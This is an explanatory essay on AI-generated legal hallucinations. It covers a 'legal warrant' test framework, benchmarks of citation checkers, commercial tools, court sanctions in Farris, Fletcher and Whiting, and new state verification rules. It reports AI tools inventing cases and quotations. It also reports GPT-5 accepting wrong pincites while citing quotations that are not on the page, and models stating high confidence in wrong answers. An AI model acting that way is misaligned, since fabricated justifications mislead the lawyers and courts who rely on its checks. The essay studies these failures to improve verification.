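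### Judging the claim, the source and the setting together

Most tests of legal AI check whether the answer is correct or whether the citation is real and relevant. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that neither is enough, and propose testing whether the law entitles the system to make the claim it makes. They call this *legal warrant* and write it as a relation among three things:

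W(c, a, k)

Here c is a claim, a is the authority offered for it (or a note that there is none), and k is the legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the case. The relation holds when the authority

1. exists,
2. supports the claim,
3. applies in that context,
4. is current on that date, and
5. has the status that the answer gives it.

The first four are close to the four questions a careful lawyer asks about any cited case. The fifth covers honest labeling. A dissent can support the claim that one justice took a certain view, but not that this view is the law.

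Only consequential claims need this treatment. In a tool for lawyers, these are statements that would need a supporting authority in a brief or research note. In a tool for the public, they are statements that might lead a reasonable person to act differently.

In their main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, with judgment entered on May 1, 2026, asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The system answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule is real and sets a 30-day deadline for civil appeals, but the next paragraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), extends the deadline to 60 days if the federal government or one of its agencies is on either side of the case.

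The thirtieth day is a Sunday, so the wrong rule would put the deadline on Monday, June 1, when it is actually June 30. A person who believed the answer and missed the June 1 date might give up an appeal with four weeks left to file it.

If the opponent is instead a private company, as in *Farmer v. FilmTec*, the same answer with the same citation is correct. Only k has changed, while c and a are the same, so no test that looks only at the claim and the source can tell the good answer from the bad one. This is the best argument for the proposal, and it doesn't depend on any experiment.

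Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight ways in which warrant can fail. The examples here are mostly from cases already discussed:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The case, rule or quotation does not exist | The three quotations in *Farris* |
| Attribution | A real source does not support the claim | *Washington* as a reversal |
| Authority status | The answer presents a weaker source as controlling | The bomb remark in *Riley* as a holding |
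| Jurisdiction | The law comes from the wrong place or court system | Ohio's phone-search rule in a Texas federal court |
| Temporality | The rule is obsolete or not yet in force | *Chevron* deference after *Loper Bright* |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case, the burden of proof or the standard of review | Treating a refusal to dismiss a lawsuit as a win for the plaintiff |
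| False-premise compliance | The answer goes along with a mistake in the question | Explaining why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell* |
| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident when the law or the facts are uncertain | Giving a tenant a filing deadline without asking where the tenant lives |

An answer can fail in several of these ways at once. Unlike the table of forms above, the list classifies an invented quotation as an existence error even when the case is real. That is a reasonable choice, but a report of "existence errors" could then mix invented cases with invented quotations attributed to real cases.

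Their scheme also records how far a source supports a claim, with seven labels: direct, inferential, partial, contradiction, no address, out of scope and unsettled. The 30-day answer has partial support because the rule establishes a narrower claim about ordinary civil cases. *Washington* would be a contradiction. *Anthony* is harder to place because it partly supports the statement that the court vacated an increase but doesn't address the reason given in the brief. A checker limited to "supported" or "not supported" would lose that difference, which a lawyer needs to correct the sentence.

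An argument can be warranted even if it loses, but the person making it has to state the current law accurately, make clear that they are asking for an extension or a change, and disclose the authority against it.

### What 18 hand-written answers can show

To try out the labels, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six questions and three answers to each. For each question, one answer gave a standard rule or went along with the question, one refused to help, and one gave a careful reply with the right conditions. None of the 18 answers came from an AI system. They then divided the answers into 42 pairs, each matching a claim with the authority it offered or relied on.

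According to the labels printed with each answer, all 18 answers passed on existence and relevance, but only 13 passed on warrant. The five that failed were all standard answers. The sixth standard answer passed because it was about the private company, for which 30 days is correct.

The refusals also passed on warrant, because they claimed almost nothing. The scheme therefore separately scores whether the system responded sensibly, by answering, narrowing the claim, asking for a missing fact, warning, declining or correcting the question. All six refusals failed on that score, and only 7 of the 18 answers passed.

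These figures show that someone can apply the labels and that an answer can pass on one while failing on another. They can't show how often real tools make these errors because, as the researchers acknowledge, they wrote the answers to bring the errors out. The researchers describe every standard answer as citing a real source, but two of the six, on Justice Ginsburg and on the tenant's deadline, cite nothing and pass on existence only because they contain nothing fake. The pilot also doesn't establish that two lawyers working separately would choose the same labels, which is a real worry for cases like *Anthony*.

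A first test set of 250 questions would take an estimated 125 to 250 hours of expert time, and hard questions could take longer. That is comparable to the more than 200 hours of professional review that went into LegalHalBench, an existing test on Chinese law. LegalHalBench checks whether the statutes in an answer exist and are relevant, and CitaLaw checks whether a cited source supports the sentence it accompanies. These tests cover part of the same ground, but the 30-day answer would do well on such measures because the rule exists, it is relevant, and the sentence "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) says 30 days" is true.

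Taranukhin and Shwartz predict that their method will find the most additional errors in attribution, authority status, procedural posture and the choice of response. To test this, they suggest starting with 20 to 50 questions, answers from several public systems, and two people labeling each answer. They concede that collecting the extra detail is less urgent if it rarely changes which systems look better or what seems to be wrong with them.

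## Automated citation checkers

An automated citation checker can confirm that *Finley* exists without AI, by searching a list of published decisions for 477 F.3d 250. Checkers are much worse at reading the opinion to confirm that it supports the sentence in the brief.

### What a lookup proves

The simplest checkers use a service like the one that the nonprofit behind CourtListener launched in April 2024, when it covered nearly ten million citations. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024) presents it as a guardrail for people who write legal documents with AI. It now covers 18.1 million citations, according to the manual, Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. A user sends up to about 50 pages of text, and the program finds the citations, looks up as many as 250 of them and returns a code for each:

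| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The database has a decision at that place | 576 U.S. 644 (*Obergefell v. Hodges*) |
| 300 | More than one decision matches | 1 H. 150, where "H." could be an Ohio, Hawaii or New York series |
| 400 | The program knows no such reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 404 | The format is valid, but the database has no such decision | 1 U.S. 200 |

A code of 200 means that a decision begins on the cited page, but it may not be the decision the writer named. The false *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* citation would return a 200 because its number belongs to *Malcolm*. The service also skips statutes and short references such as "*id.* at 508".

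A 404 code doesn't prove that a case is invented. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appeals briefs filed by lawyers before ChatGPT existed, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them. Most of the unmatched citations used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. A checker that treated every missing case as a fabrication would have wrongly flagged about one in ten of the citations in the study.

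LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a journalist's trial of an early citation checker. The tool caught the citations that the journalist had made up, but it gave the same "not found" message for real cases that had only a Westlaw number. It also rejected some real cases because the brief abbreviated their names, as in "U.S. Dep't of Justice". Clearbrief, a competitor, says it avoids the problem with Westlaw numbers by matching them to cases in three other databases. According to LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025), users can upload a PDF of any case that Clearbrief can't display.

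### Planting errors in real briefs

To test the harder work, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, a collection of documents with known errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 of the old appeals briefs and planted errors in half of them. They then added 300 statements in which chatbots from 2023 had described what a case held, most of them wrongly. The 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are bad. There are five types of error:

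| Type of error | What the researchers put in | Number | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A made-up reporter with a random volume and page | 158 | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | The name or number of a different real case | 189 | 100% |
| Incorrect pincite | An earlier page of the same opinion | 177 | 52.8% |
| Verbatim misquote | Synonyms for one or two of the quoted words | 167 | 95.2% |
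| Content misrepresentation | An altered holding, or a chatbot's false account of one | 416 | 83.2% |

(The last column comes from the 390 excerpts that the researchers set aside for testing.)

GPT-5 caught every non-existent citation, but at least one was easy to catch. "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" cites a reporter that doesn't exist, so a plain list of reporter names would expose it. Chatbots usually invent cases in real reporters such as F.3d, which such a list would miss. The citations with mismatched case names are a better test, because an invented case with a plausible number often leads to a real case with a different name. GPT-5 caught all of those too.

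### How the agent works

GPT-5 did the checking as an agent that chose its own searches. It kept a written record of every citation, quotation and stated holding in the excerpt, and marked each one correct, hallucinated or pending. At each step it read the record, picked one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation, searching the web or searching inside an opinion, and updated the record with what it had learned. It stopped when it had finished or had taken 30 steps. Liu and colleagues call the method Bayesian optimal experimental design, after the statistical practice of choosing the most informative experiment, although the agent records its beliefs as sentences rather than probabilities.

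One excerpt quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and cited them to "130 S. Ct. at 608-09". The agent looked up page 608 and got a 404 error because the opinion begins on page 599. It noted the doubt, tried page 599 and found the case. Both phrases were in the opinion, but CourtListener's copy had no page numbers. A web search found other documents with page references, but they didn't settle whether the cited pages were right. The agent marked the quotations correct and left the page citation pending.

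With tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of all the errors, compared with 58.2% without them. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, or between four and five per citation. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations would take about 175 steps. GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, which accounted for more than a third of the errors it missed.

### Most of the alarms were false

The F1 score combines recall (here, the share of errors found) and precision (the share of alarms that are right):

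F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5's F1 score was only 55.0%, which is low for a checker with 84.4% recall. Solving the formula for precision explains why:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

Liu and colleagues report the same figure, 40.8%, so about three in five alarms were false. The scoring was also fairly lenient, because an alarm counted as right if the flagged words contained the planted error or were part of it, even if the agent had flagged them for the wrong reason.

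Precision would be lower still on ordinary briefs, because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations are bad. If b is the share of bad citations, r is the recall and f is the number of false alarms per sound citation, then

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

For GPT-5 on the benchmark, f comes to about 0.40, if each alarm concerns one citation. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the newer Opus 4.8 model. It found fewer errors (62.8%) but had 76.1% precision, so its f is about 0.06. If r and f stay the same as bad citations become rarer, precision falls quickly:

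| Share of citations that are bad | GPT-5's precision | Claude Code's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (the benchmark) | 41% | 76% |
| 10% | 19% | 52% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

In a brief with 100 citations, five of them bad, GPT-5 would find about four of the five and raise 38 false alarms. Claude Code would find about three and raise six false alarms. A lawyer who plans to read every case anyway might prefer GPT-5, but a law clerk with many briefs to check would probably stop reading its alarms.

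A few of the apparent false alarms were real errors. GPT-5 found more than ten mistakes that the human authors had made in the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, and the researchers corrected their answer key.

### The effect of missing sources

The agents could not use Westlaw or Lexis. The test excerpts contained 132 valid citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of these as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 33 and confirmed 40 others by other means, such as finding another court document that cited the same case. Claude Code flagged only 14, because when the citation number returned no result it often searched for the opinion itself, which can confirm that the case exists but not that the number belongs to it.

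Missing sources explain much of Gemini's problems but only a little of GPT-5's. The published percentages are consistent with a test set containing 314 errors, of which GPT-5 found 265 while raising about 650 alarms. About 385 of those alarms would then be false, and the 33 missing cases can account for only a small part of them.

Liu and colleagues also blame missing sources for the poor results on pincites. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which for many cases are available only on Westlaw and Lexis. But models struggle with pincites even when they have the right page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models a passage from a real document and the text of the page it cited, and asked whether the page supported the passage. In the hardest version, Verma had changed only the page number. GPT-5 caught 77.0% of these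 errors in briefs and 55.5% in court opinions. Since the Princeton excerpts come from briefs, the comparison suggests that better access would help with pincites but still leave many errors undetected.

One passage quoted a Third Circuit case as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", and Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371. Page 371 is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway and supported it with a quotation that isn't on the page. It invented a similar justification for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, so a lawyer who reads the checker's explanation instead of the page could be misled a second time.

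Ordinary text search would help here. When GPT-5 missed an error in a passage that contained a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. Telling the models to check for the exact words and not to settle for a related topic also helped, but it made them more suspicious of everything. On court opinions, GPT-5's recall on wrong pages rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while the share of sound citations it rejected rose from 11.6% to 16.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the fewest sound citations, about 4%, but caught only 36.5% of the wrong pages. (Some of the wrong pages may have supported the passage by chance, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.)

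Models do better when given a whole opinion and a short claim about it. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 claims about recent decisions of New York's highest court. The models had to label each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the opinion. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, labeled 97% correctly, but the researchers had also used it to prepare the test, which may have given it an advantage.

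All seven models accepted claims that the opinion didn't address more often than claims it contradicted, with average rates of 15.4% and 4.3%. A model can catch a contradiction by finding one sentence, but it has to consider the whole opinion to establish that something is never mentioned. Unfortunately, a drafting tool that embellishes a real case often adds details that the opinion doesn't address.

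### Declining to answer

A checker can abstain on doubtful citations and leave them to a person. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir's multiple-choice experiment, the generative models chose a holding instead of abstaining in 38% to 86% of the 1,670 questions that had no right answer.

Demir also tested four decision models, a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each possible answer, including "none of these", instead of generating text. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the 1,670 questions. But it also abstained on 26% of the questions that had a right answer, while every text-generating model did so on fewer than 8%. Jev's error rate is therefore low partly because it abstains more often in general, even when one of the answers is right.

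Probabilities are useful for checking only if they are calibrated. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability are right, and likewise for other probabilities. A chatbot's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna chose a holding in 60% of the questions that had no right answer, and its average stated confidence in those choices was 91%.

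With calibrated probabilities, a user can decide how much risk to accept. Suppose a wrong citation does k times as much harm as an unnecessary check by a person. The arithmetic is then the same as for a test that deducts k points for a wrong guess, and the user should accept an answer only if its probability p of being right is high enough that

p > k / (k + 1)

If a wrong citation is five times as bad as a wasted check, the model's confidence should be at least 83% before a citation is accepted without a check. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 91%. These thresholds are useless if the model is overconfident, because wrong citations would pass them too.

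A second model can also serve as a check. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only when pplx-decider, a decision model from Perplexity, chose the same one. On 3,720 of the questions, this halved the wrong citations:

| Result | Gemini alone | Both models must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| Wrong citation | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary check by a person | 3.0% | 12.7% |

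If a wrong citation is k times as bad as a wasted check, the total penalty is 18.4k + 3.0 for Gemini alone and 9.4k + 12.7 for the pair. These are equal when k is about 1.08, so the second model is worth using if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than a wasted check. It adds only about 1% to the computing bill. For a lawyer who might face sanctions, k is surely much higher, but Demir knows of no attempt to measure it. At k = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less.

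The exact percentages belong to a multiple-choice test, but the trade-off between the two kinds of error should apply more widely.

### Checkers on sale

Companies now sell many checkers, which differ in what they claim to check and where they look:

| Product | What it is meant to find | Where it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | Citations that it can't verify, including in other people's documents | Westlaw |
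| Filevine's LOIS | Invented cases, altered quotations, misdescribed holdings | CourtListener, plus licensed material |
| Clearbrief Cite Check Report | Doubtful citations to cases and to the evidence | LexisNexis, Fastcase and vLex |
| BriefCatch RealityCheck | Invented cases, misquotes, wrong holdings | A case database, with AI analysis |
| LawDroid CiteCheck AI | Invalid case citations | CourtListener and other public databases |

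Artificial Lawyer's *Clearbrief Launches Anti-Hallucination Feature* (2025) mentions that Westlaw added its citation checker in September 2025. Black's *Fighting Hallucinations* lists several others, including one that costs $19.99 per document and two that are free. Black advises buyers to ask for accuracy figures and find out which case-law database a tool uses. LawDroid's trouble with Westlaw numbers shows why the database matters.

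Nearly all the evidence about these products comes from the companies that sell them. The most detailed comes from Filevine, which tested its checker on documents from 68 federal matters in which a judge had already identified possible AI fabrications. Legal Tech Monitor reports that the checker verified 61.8% of the 2,073 citations and flagged the other 38.2% for a lawyer to review. It marked 8.4% of all the citations as severe, meaning that the citation misdescribed the holding or led to the wrong case or to none. An average document, with about 30 citations, would therefore have had 11 or 12 flags, two or three of them severe.

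Filevine says the checker caught the errors the judges had flagged. One brief quoted the Second Circuit as requiring fault "of the sanctioned party" where the court had written "of the deponent". Another cited a case to show that a California statute creates a duty to summon medical care, but the court in that case wrote that the statute gives broad immunity, and the plaintiff lost.

These are the kinds of error that matter, but the test can't show how often the checker is wrong. Every document came from a matter where a judge had found problems, so there were no ordinary briefs on which to count false alarms. The published results also don't include how many flags were justified, and some flags mean only that the software couldn't open the case. Filevine's *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* reports that the company started with 103 matters and left out 35. In nine of those 35, the judge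 had found no AI hallucination, usually because the error was a misquotation or an accidental misattribution. Testing those nine could have shown whether the checker also catches human mistakes.

Thomson Reuters makes a broader promise, calling its rebuilt CoCounsel "fiduciary-grade", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. This includes linking every citation to a source the lawyer can open and read. Links make checking easier, but the *Farris* brief could have met this condition by linking to *United States v. Washington* and still have got the result of that case backwards.

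No outside group seems to have published error rates for any of these checkers. Outside groups could measure them with the Princeton benchmark, which is public. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies test checkers on it before buying one, though a checker's score would depend partly on whether it can access the cases.

### When the checker shares the drafter's weaknesses

Lawyers can now use the same tools for drafting and for checking citations. In *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, O'Diah (2026) suggests using Claude with CourtListener both to write a research memo and to verify citations. Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026) describes the same two uses in Gemini. Thomson Reuters (2026) offers Westlaw's content, KeyCite verification and its own language model together.

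The value of the check depends on where the mistake came from. If a model invents a case from memory, the lookup will fail even if the research tool and the checker share a database. If the mistake comes from the database, a second search of the same database will probably repeat it. For example, if a decision is missing from CourtListener, Claude won't find it there when writing the memo or when checking it. Another company's checker may not help, since LawDroid and Filevine also rely on CourtListener, although Filevine adds other material.

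A misreading is more likely to survive if the same model writes the description of a case and checks it. A model that has read *Washington* and concluded that the court reversed the sentence increase may well reach the same conclusion when it reads the opinion again. But if it wrote the description from memory and opens the opinion only for the check, it has new evidence and a good chance of correcting itself. So a checker that uses the same model can still be useful if it has to find the supporting passage and show it to the lawyer.

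None of these studies measured how well a model catches its own mistakes. The false holdings in the Princeton benchmark came from Qwen3 and 2023 chatbots, so GPT-5's 83.2% recall was measured on other models' errors. If five citations in 100 misstate a holding, a checker with that recall would miss fewer than one of them on average. If it caught only half of its own model's errors, it would miss two or three.

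Two different models can also make the same mistake. When Demir required Gemini and pplx-decider to agree, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4%, so in about half of Gemini's errors, pplx-decider had chosen the same wrong holding. Training can also pass errors from one model to another. Demir trained a small Qwen3 model only on Jev's probabilities, and it chose wrong holdings and abstained unnecessarily at almost the same rates as Jev.

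The New York test has the best data on shared errors. Demir and Canbaz recommend combining models because at least one of the seven was right on all but 8 of the 3,396 claims. But four or more models were wrong together on 158 claims (4.7%). Judging by their individual accuracy, this would have happened on only about four claims if their errors were independent. The best model alone was wrong on about 3%, so a simple majority vote could have done worse than that model.

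This is partly because the models have all learned the same law. One claim described a case as being about "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion cites only the section number of the statute that makes this a crime, yet most of the models marked the claim as supported, probably because they had learned the section's contents in training. What they had learned was correct in this example, and a lawyer might not object. But relying on training in this way would do serious harm if the law had changed since then, because several models could all mark a claim as supported based on the old rule.

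## Who has to verify citations, and who bears the cost

The person who signs a brief is responsible for a bad citation in it, even if several models marked it as valid. This was the law before lawyers had chatbots, and most of the new 2026 rules restate it. When signers don't check their citations, other people have to do it, though they never agreed to.

### The signer's duty

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 requires lawyers and people who represent themselves to make an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances before they file a paper in a federal trial court. By filing, they certify that existing law supports their legal arguments or that there is a serious argument for changing the law.

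Lawyers also have professional duties, which most states base on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). They must be competent, which includes keeping up with the technology of their work. They must also be candid with the court and supervise their assistants. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit found that Steven Howe had fallen short on all three duties. He hadn't learned how CoCounsel could go wrong, he gave the court false quotations, and he relied on an unnamed staff member to oversee the program's work. The judges added that lawyers must take this care even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

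Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which Williams quotes, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". That approach is sensible for a first sort through thousands of documents but offers little protection for a citation in a brief. *Farris* requires lawyers to examine every citation they present. Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, quotes a California appeals court's rule that no filed paper should contain a citation the lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

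England's High Court took a similar position in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), where a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing dispute. In a companion case, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, whether they or someone else did the research. The possible penalties range from public criticism to contempt of court and referral to the police.

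### *Fletcher* and *Whiting*

In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined Heather Hersh $2,500 over a reply brief. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, lists 16 made-up quotations and five other serious misstatements, including a claim that a decision had reversed a sanction when it had affirmed one. Hersh blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", but the judges checked the case summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the quotations. Hersh admitted using AI only when the court asked directly. She said she had used it only to organize arguments and break up long paragraphs, and the judges did not believe her. Elrod writes that a more honest response would probably have brought a lighter penalty.

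The appeal had succeeded in January, when the Fifth Circuit threw out about $33,000 in sanctions against Hersh's colleague and their law firm, so there were real arguments to make.

*Whiting*, decided in March, involved three appeals over a 2022 fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. The Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in the briefs of Van Irion and Russ Egli. It ordered them to supply a copy of every authority and to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they used AI and how they checked the citations. They replied that the order was void because the clerk had signed it. The court made them pay the other side's legal fees for all three appeals, double costs, and a fine of $15,000 each. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog points out that nobody established that AI wrote the briefs. The penalties didn't depend on whether it had.

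The *Fletcher* brief contained four false quotations from *Fox v. Vice*, a real Supreme Court decision about legal fees, and the *Whiting* brief contained three. A program that checked only whether the case existed would have missed all seven.

Rule 11 doesn't cover appeals, so appeals courts use other powers. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 46(c) lets them discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar", and Rule 38 lets them award costs and fees for a frivolous appeal. Bush holds that Rule 38 covers an appeal the lawyers argued with fake cases, even if the appeal might have had some merit. To impose the $15,000 fines, though, the court needed its inherent authority, which in the Sixth Circuit requires bad faith or something close to it. The court could easily find bad faith because the two lawyers had defied a court order. Bad faith would be much harder to find in someone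 like Howe, who was careless and then apologized. He lost his fee and his place in the case, but the court didn't fine him.

Penalties vary even for similar errors. *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) contrasts *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, in which the Seventh Circuit only admonished the lawyer. *Dec* involved fewer false citations, they didn't affect the merits, and the lawyer accepted responsibility.

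### New rules

Several states are writing the duty to verify into rules of their own:

| Place | What the rule requires | Whom it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Authorities in a filing must exist and be accurately cited | Lawyers and self-represented people | In force since June 15, 2026 |
| New York | Users must review AI-assisted filings and make sure nothing in them is made up | Lawyers and self-represented people, if the judge adopts the model rule | Available to judges since June 1, 2026 |
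| California (statute) | Lawyers must personally verify citations and disclose AI use to the court | Lawyers | Signed September 30, 2026 |
| California (candor rule) | Lawyers must verify that authorities exist and are not misstated or taken out of context | Lawyers | Proposed; second comment period ended August 6, 2026 |
| California (court policies) | Courts must have policies on generative AI that address false output | Courts | In force |
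| Texas | Signers must represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Signers of filings | Proposed |

Florida and California made opposite choices about disclosure. Several local courts in Florida had issued differing orders requiring filers to disclose AI use. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) replaced these orders with one statewide rule and barred local courts from requiring disclosure.

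Under Florida's rule, signers vouch for the "good grounds" of a document only to the best of their knowledge, but the new clause about authorities has no such qualification. Read literally, it makes a person who copies a false citation in good faith responsible for a false representation, though the judge can consider good faith when choosing a penalty. The rule is less clear about whether a real case cited for the wrong holding is "accurately cited". The Texas proposal, as Demir describes it, mentions quotations and holdings, so it would more clearly cover a brief like Howe's.

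California's new statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), forbids any citation that a responsible lawyer has not "personally verified". It probably takes effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws signed this year. An earlier version used the words "personally read and verified", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Without the word "read", a lawyer could argue that running a citation checker and looking at the results is enough. The amended section also gives a lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged paper before a court can impose sanctions. This encourages quick corrections, but it also lets a lawyer leave the checking to an opponent and often avoid a penalty by correcting what the opponent finds.

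The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would make verifying citations part of a lawyer's duty of candor, whether or not AI supplied them. Midpage, which sells a legal research tool, urged the bar to focus on the lawyer's diligence and not to discourage tools that help with checking. Midpage has a commercial interest in the second point, but the first is sound, because a citation copied carelessly from a textbook misleads a judge as much as one supplied by AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, also include a guideline on diligence and verification.

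### Who does the work instead

In *Whiting*, the city's lawyers warned about the citations in a footnote to their brief, and the judges then had to verify each one. A model can produce a citation like *Berg v. Knox County* in seconds, but to check it the judges tried the Westlaw number, searched their court's own archive, and examined three trial court decisions with the same name, none of which discussed the point.

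Fines don't necessarily repay the people who did this work. The fines in both cases go to the courts, so the companies that had to answer Hersh's brief got nothing from the $2,500. The fee award in *Whiting* does compensate the city.

Besides money, clients can lose time and credibility in court. Howe's errors forced John Farris, who could not afford to hire a lawyer, to wait for new briefs. Bush adds that courts now view the cases of Irion's and Egli's clients with skepticism. Uninvolved judges can also be affected. The fake *Varghese* opinion in *Mata* listed Patrick Higginbotham, a real Fifth Circuit judge, as a member of its panel.

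Responsibility is also hard to divide when several lawyers work on one brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

### People without lawyers

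Self-represented people have the same basic duty to the court but far fewer ways to meet it. Many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. Those who do know may not be able to afford to check. Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per search and that the federal courts' own records system charges by the page. CourtListener is free, but it has no finished citator, and a person without training can't easily tell whether a case missing from it is invented.

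Telling people without lawyers not to use AI would also have a drawback. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems, and for many of them a chatbot is the only help available. A chatbot can make an incoherent filing readable, but it can also add false authority, which courts do penalize. Elrod cites a Mississippi case in which a self-represented man had to pay Amazon's costs of responding to his fabricated citations.

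### Heavier sanctions

Bush chose $15,000 partly because "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that skipping the check saves a lawyer time worth $1,500. If an unchecked brief has a 20% chance of containing a serious false citation, and courts catch half of those, the chance of a penalty is 10%, so the penalty would have to exceed $15,000 for checking to save the lawyer money. A $2,500 fine is far too small, although a lawyer's reputation and license are also at stake.

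A court sanction does not always put a lawyer's license at much risk. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports that a Los Angeles judge set a penalty one cent below the amount that would have required a notice to the State Bar. State Bar judges may be less forgiving. Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program* reports that one declined to send a lawyer accused of citing nonexistent cases to an alternative discipline program and doubted there could be grounds for doing so.

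The calculation is weak because it assumes people weigh the consequences. Howe had a clean record over 40 years and didn't understand the program, so a larger fine for somebody else might not have changed what he did. Serious warnings don't always work either. A magistrate judge found in June 2025 that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case, and the false reply brief followed a few months later. A federal court suspended Irion for five years while he was still briefing the *Whiting* appeals. These are extreme cases, and lawyers who took a warning seriously would never appear in such opinions. Nobody has measured the deterrent effect properly, and the fall in reported decisions during 2026 could come from sanctions, better models or less reporting.

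Liu and colleagues argue that large penalties may lead self-represented people who have no reliable way to check citations to stop using AI altogether, while professionals keep using it with the databases they need to check its output.

### Disclosure and certification

Disclosing AI use could help judges decide which briefs to check. In *Farris*, a file name first made the judges suspicious, but not every brief will have such a clue. Still, if a third or more of filings involve AI, as the Stanford figures for two California counties suggest, disclosure won't narrow the search much. It also doesn't show whether anyone checked the citations, and someone like Hersh may not disclose at all, though careful users will. Courts can already ask about AI use and citation checking when they have a reason to, and *Whiting* holds that such questions don't violate attorney-client privilege.

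In 2024 the Fifth Circuit considered a rule that would have made filers certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Many of the 13 public comments said that existing rules already required accuracy. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website, but the reminder didn't stop Hersh. A certificate might not have stopped her either, since her signature already carried the same duty and people tick boxes without reading them. It could still help someone who has never heard of fabricated citations, because they would see the warning just before filing. Florida's version of the certificate also covers human mistakes and doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as using AI.

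### Screening, free law and better tools

Courts could cheaply run every filing through a citation lookup when it arrives, which would catch many invented cases before an opponent or a judge spent time on them. But if the database lacks one in ten real citations, as CourtListener did in the test on old appeals briefs, an honest brief with 40 citations would trigger about four false alarms. A clerk could ask the filer for copies of those cases before anyone accused the filer of making them up, but people without Westlaw would struggle to supply them. Some filers might also treat a clean result as approval of the whole brief.

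Free access to case law would help both people and software. Liu and colleagues point to Canada, where the nonprofit CanLII provides judgments from all the country's courts and is generally complete from 2001 on. An Ontario tribunal could therefore say that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American judges can't assume that checking is that easy. But as the tribunal's remark also shows, a free database doesn't help people who don't search it. In the United States, somebody would also have to pay for complete coverage, official page numbers and a citator.

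Better research tools and checkers can prevent errors before anyone files them, and they can help people who don't know what to look for. But a tool that is usually right makes its users less watchful, and checkers still do worst on the errors that take the most reading to find. Of all these remedies, screening and free access look best for invented cases, because looking up the citation is mostly enough to catch them. A lookup can't show whether a filing misreads a real case, so the signer still has to read the case.

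### Does checking cancel the time saved?

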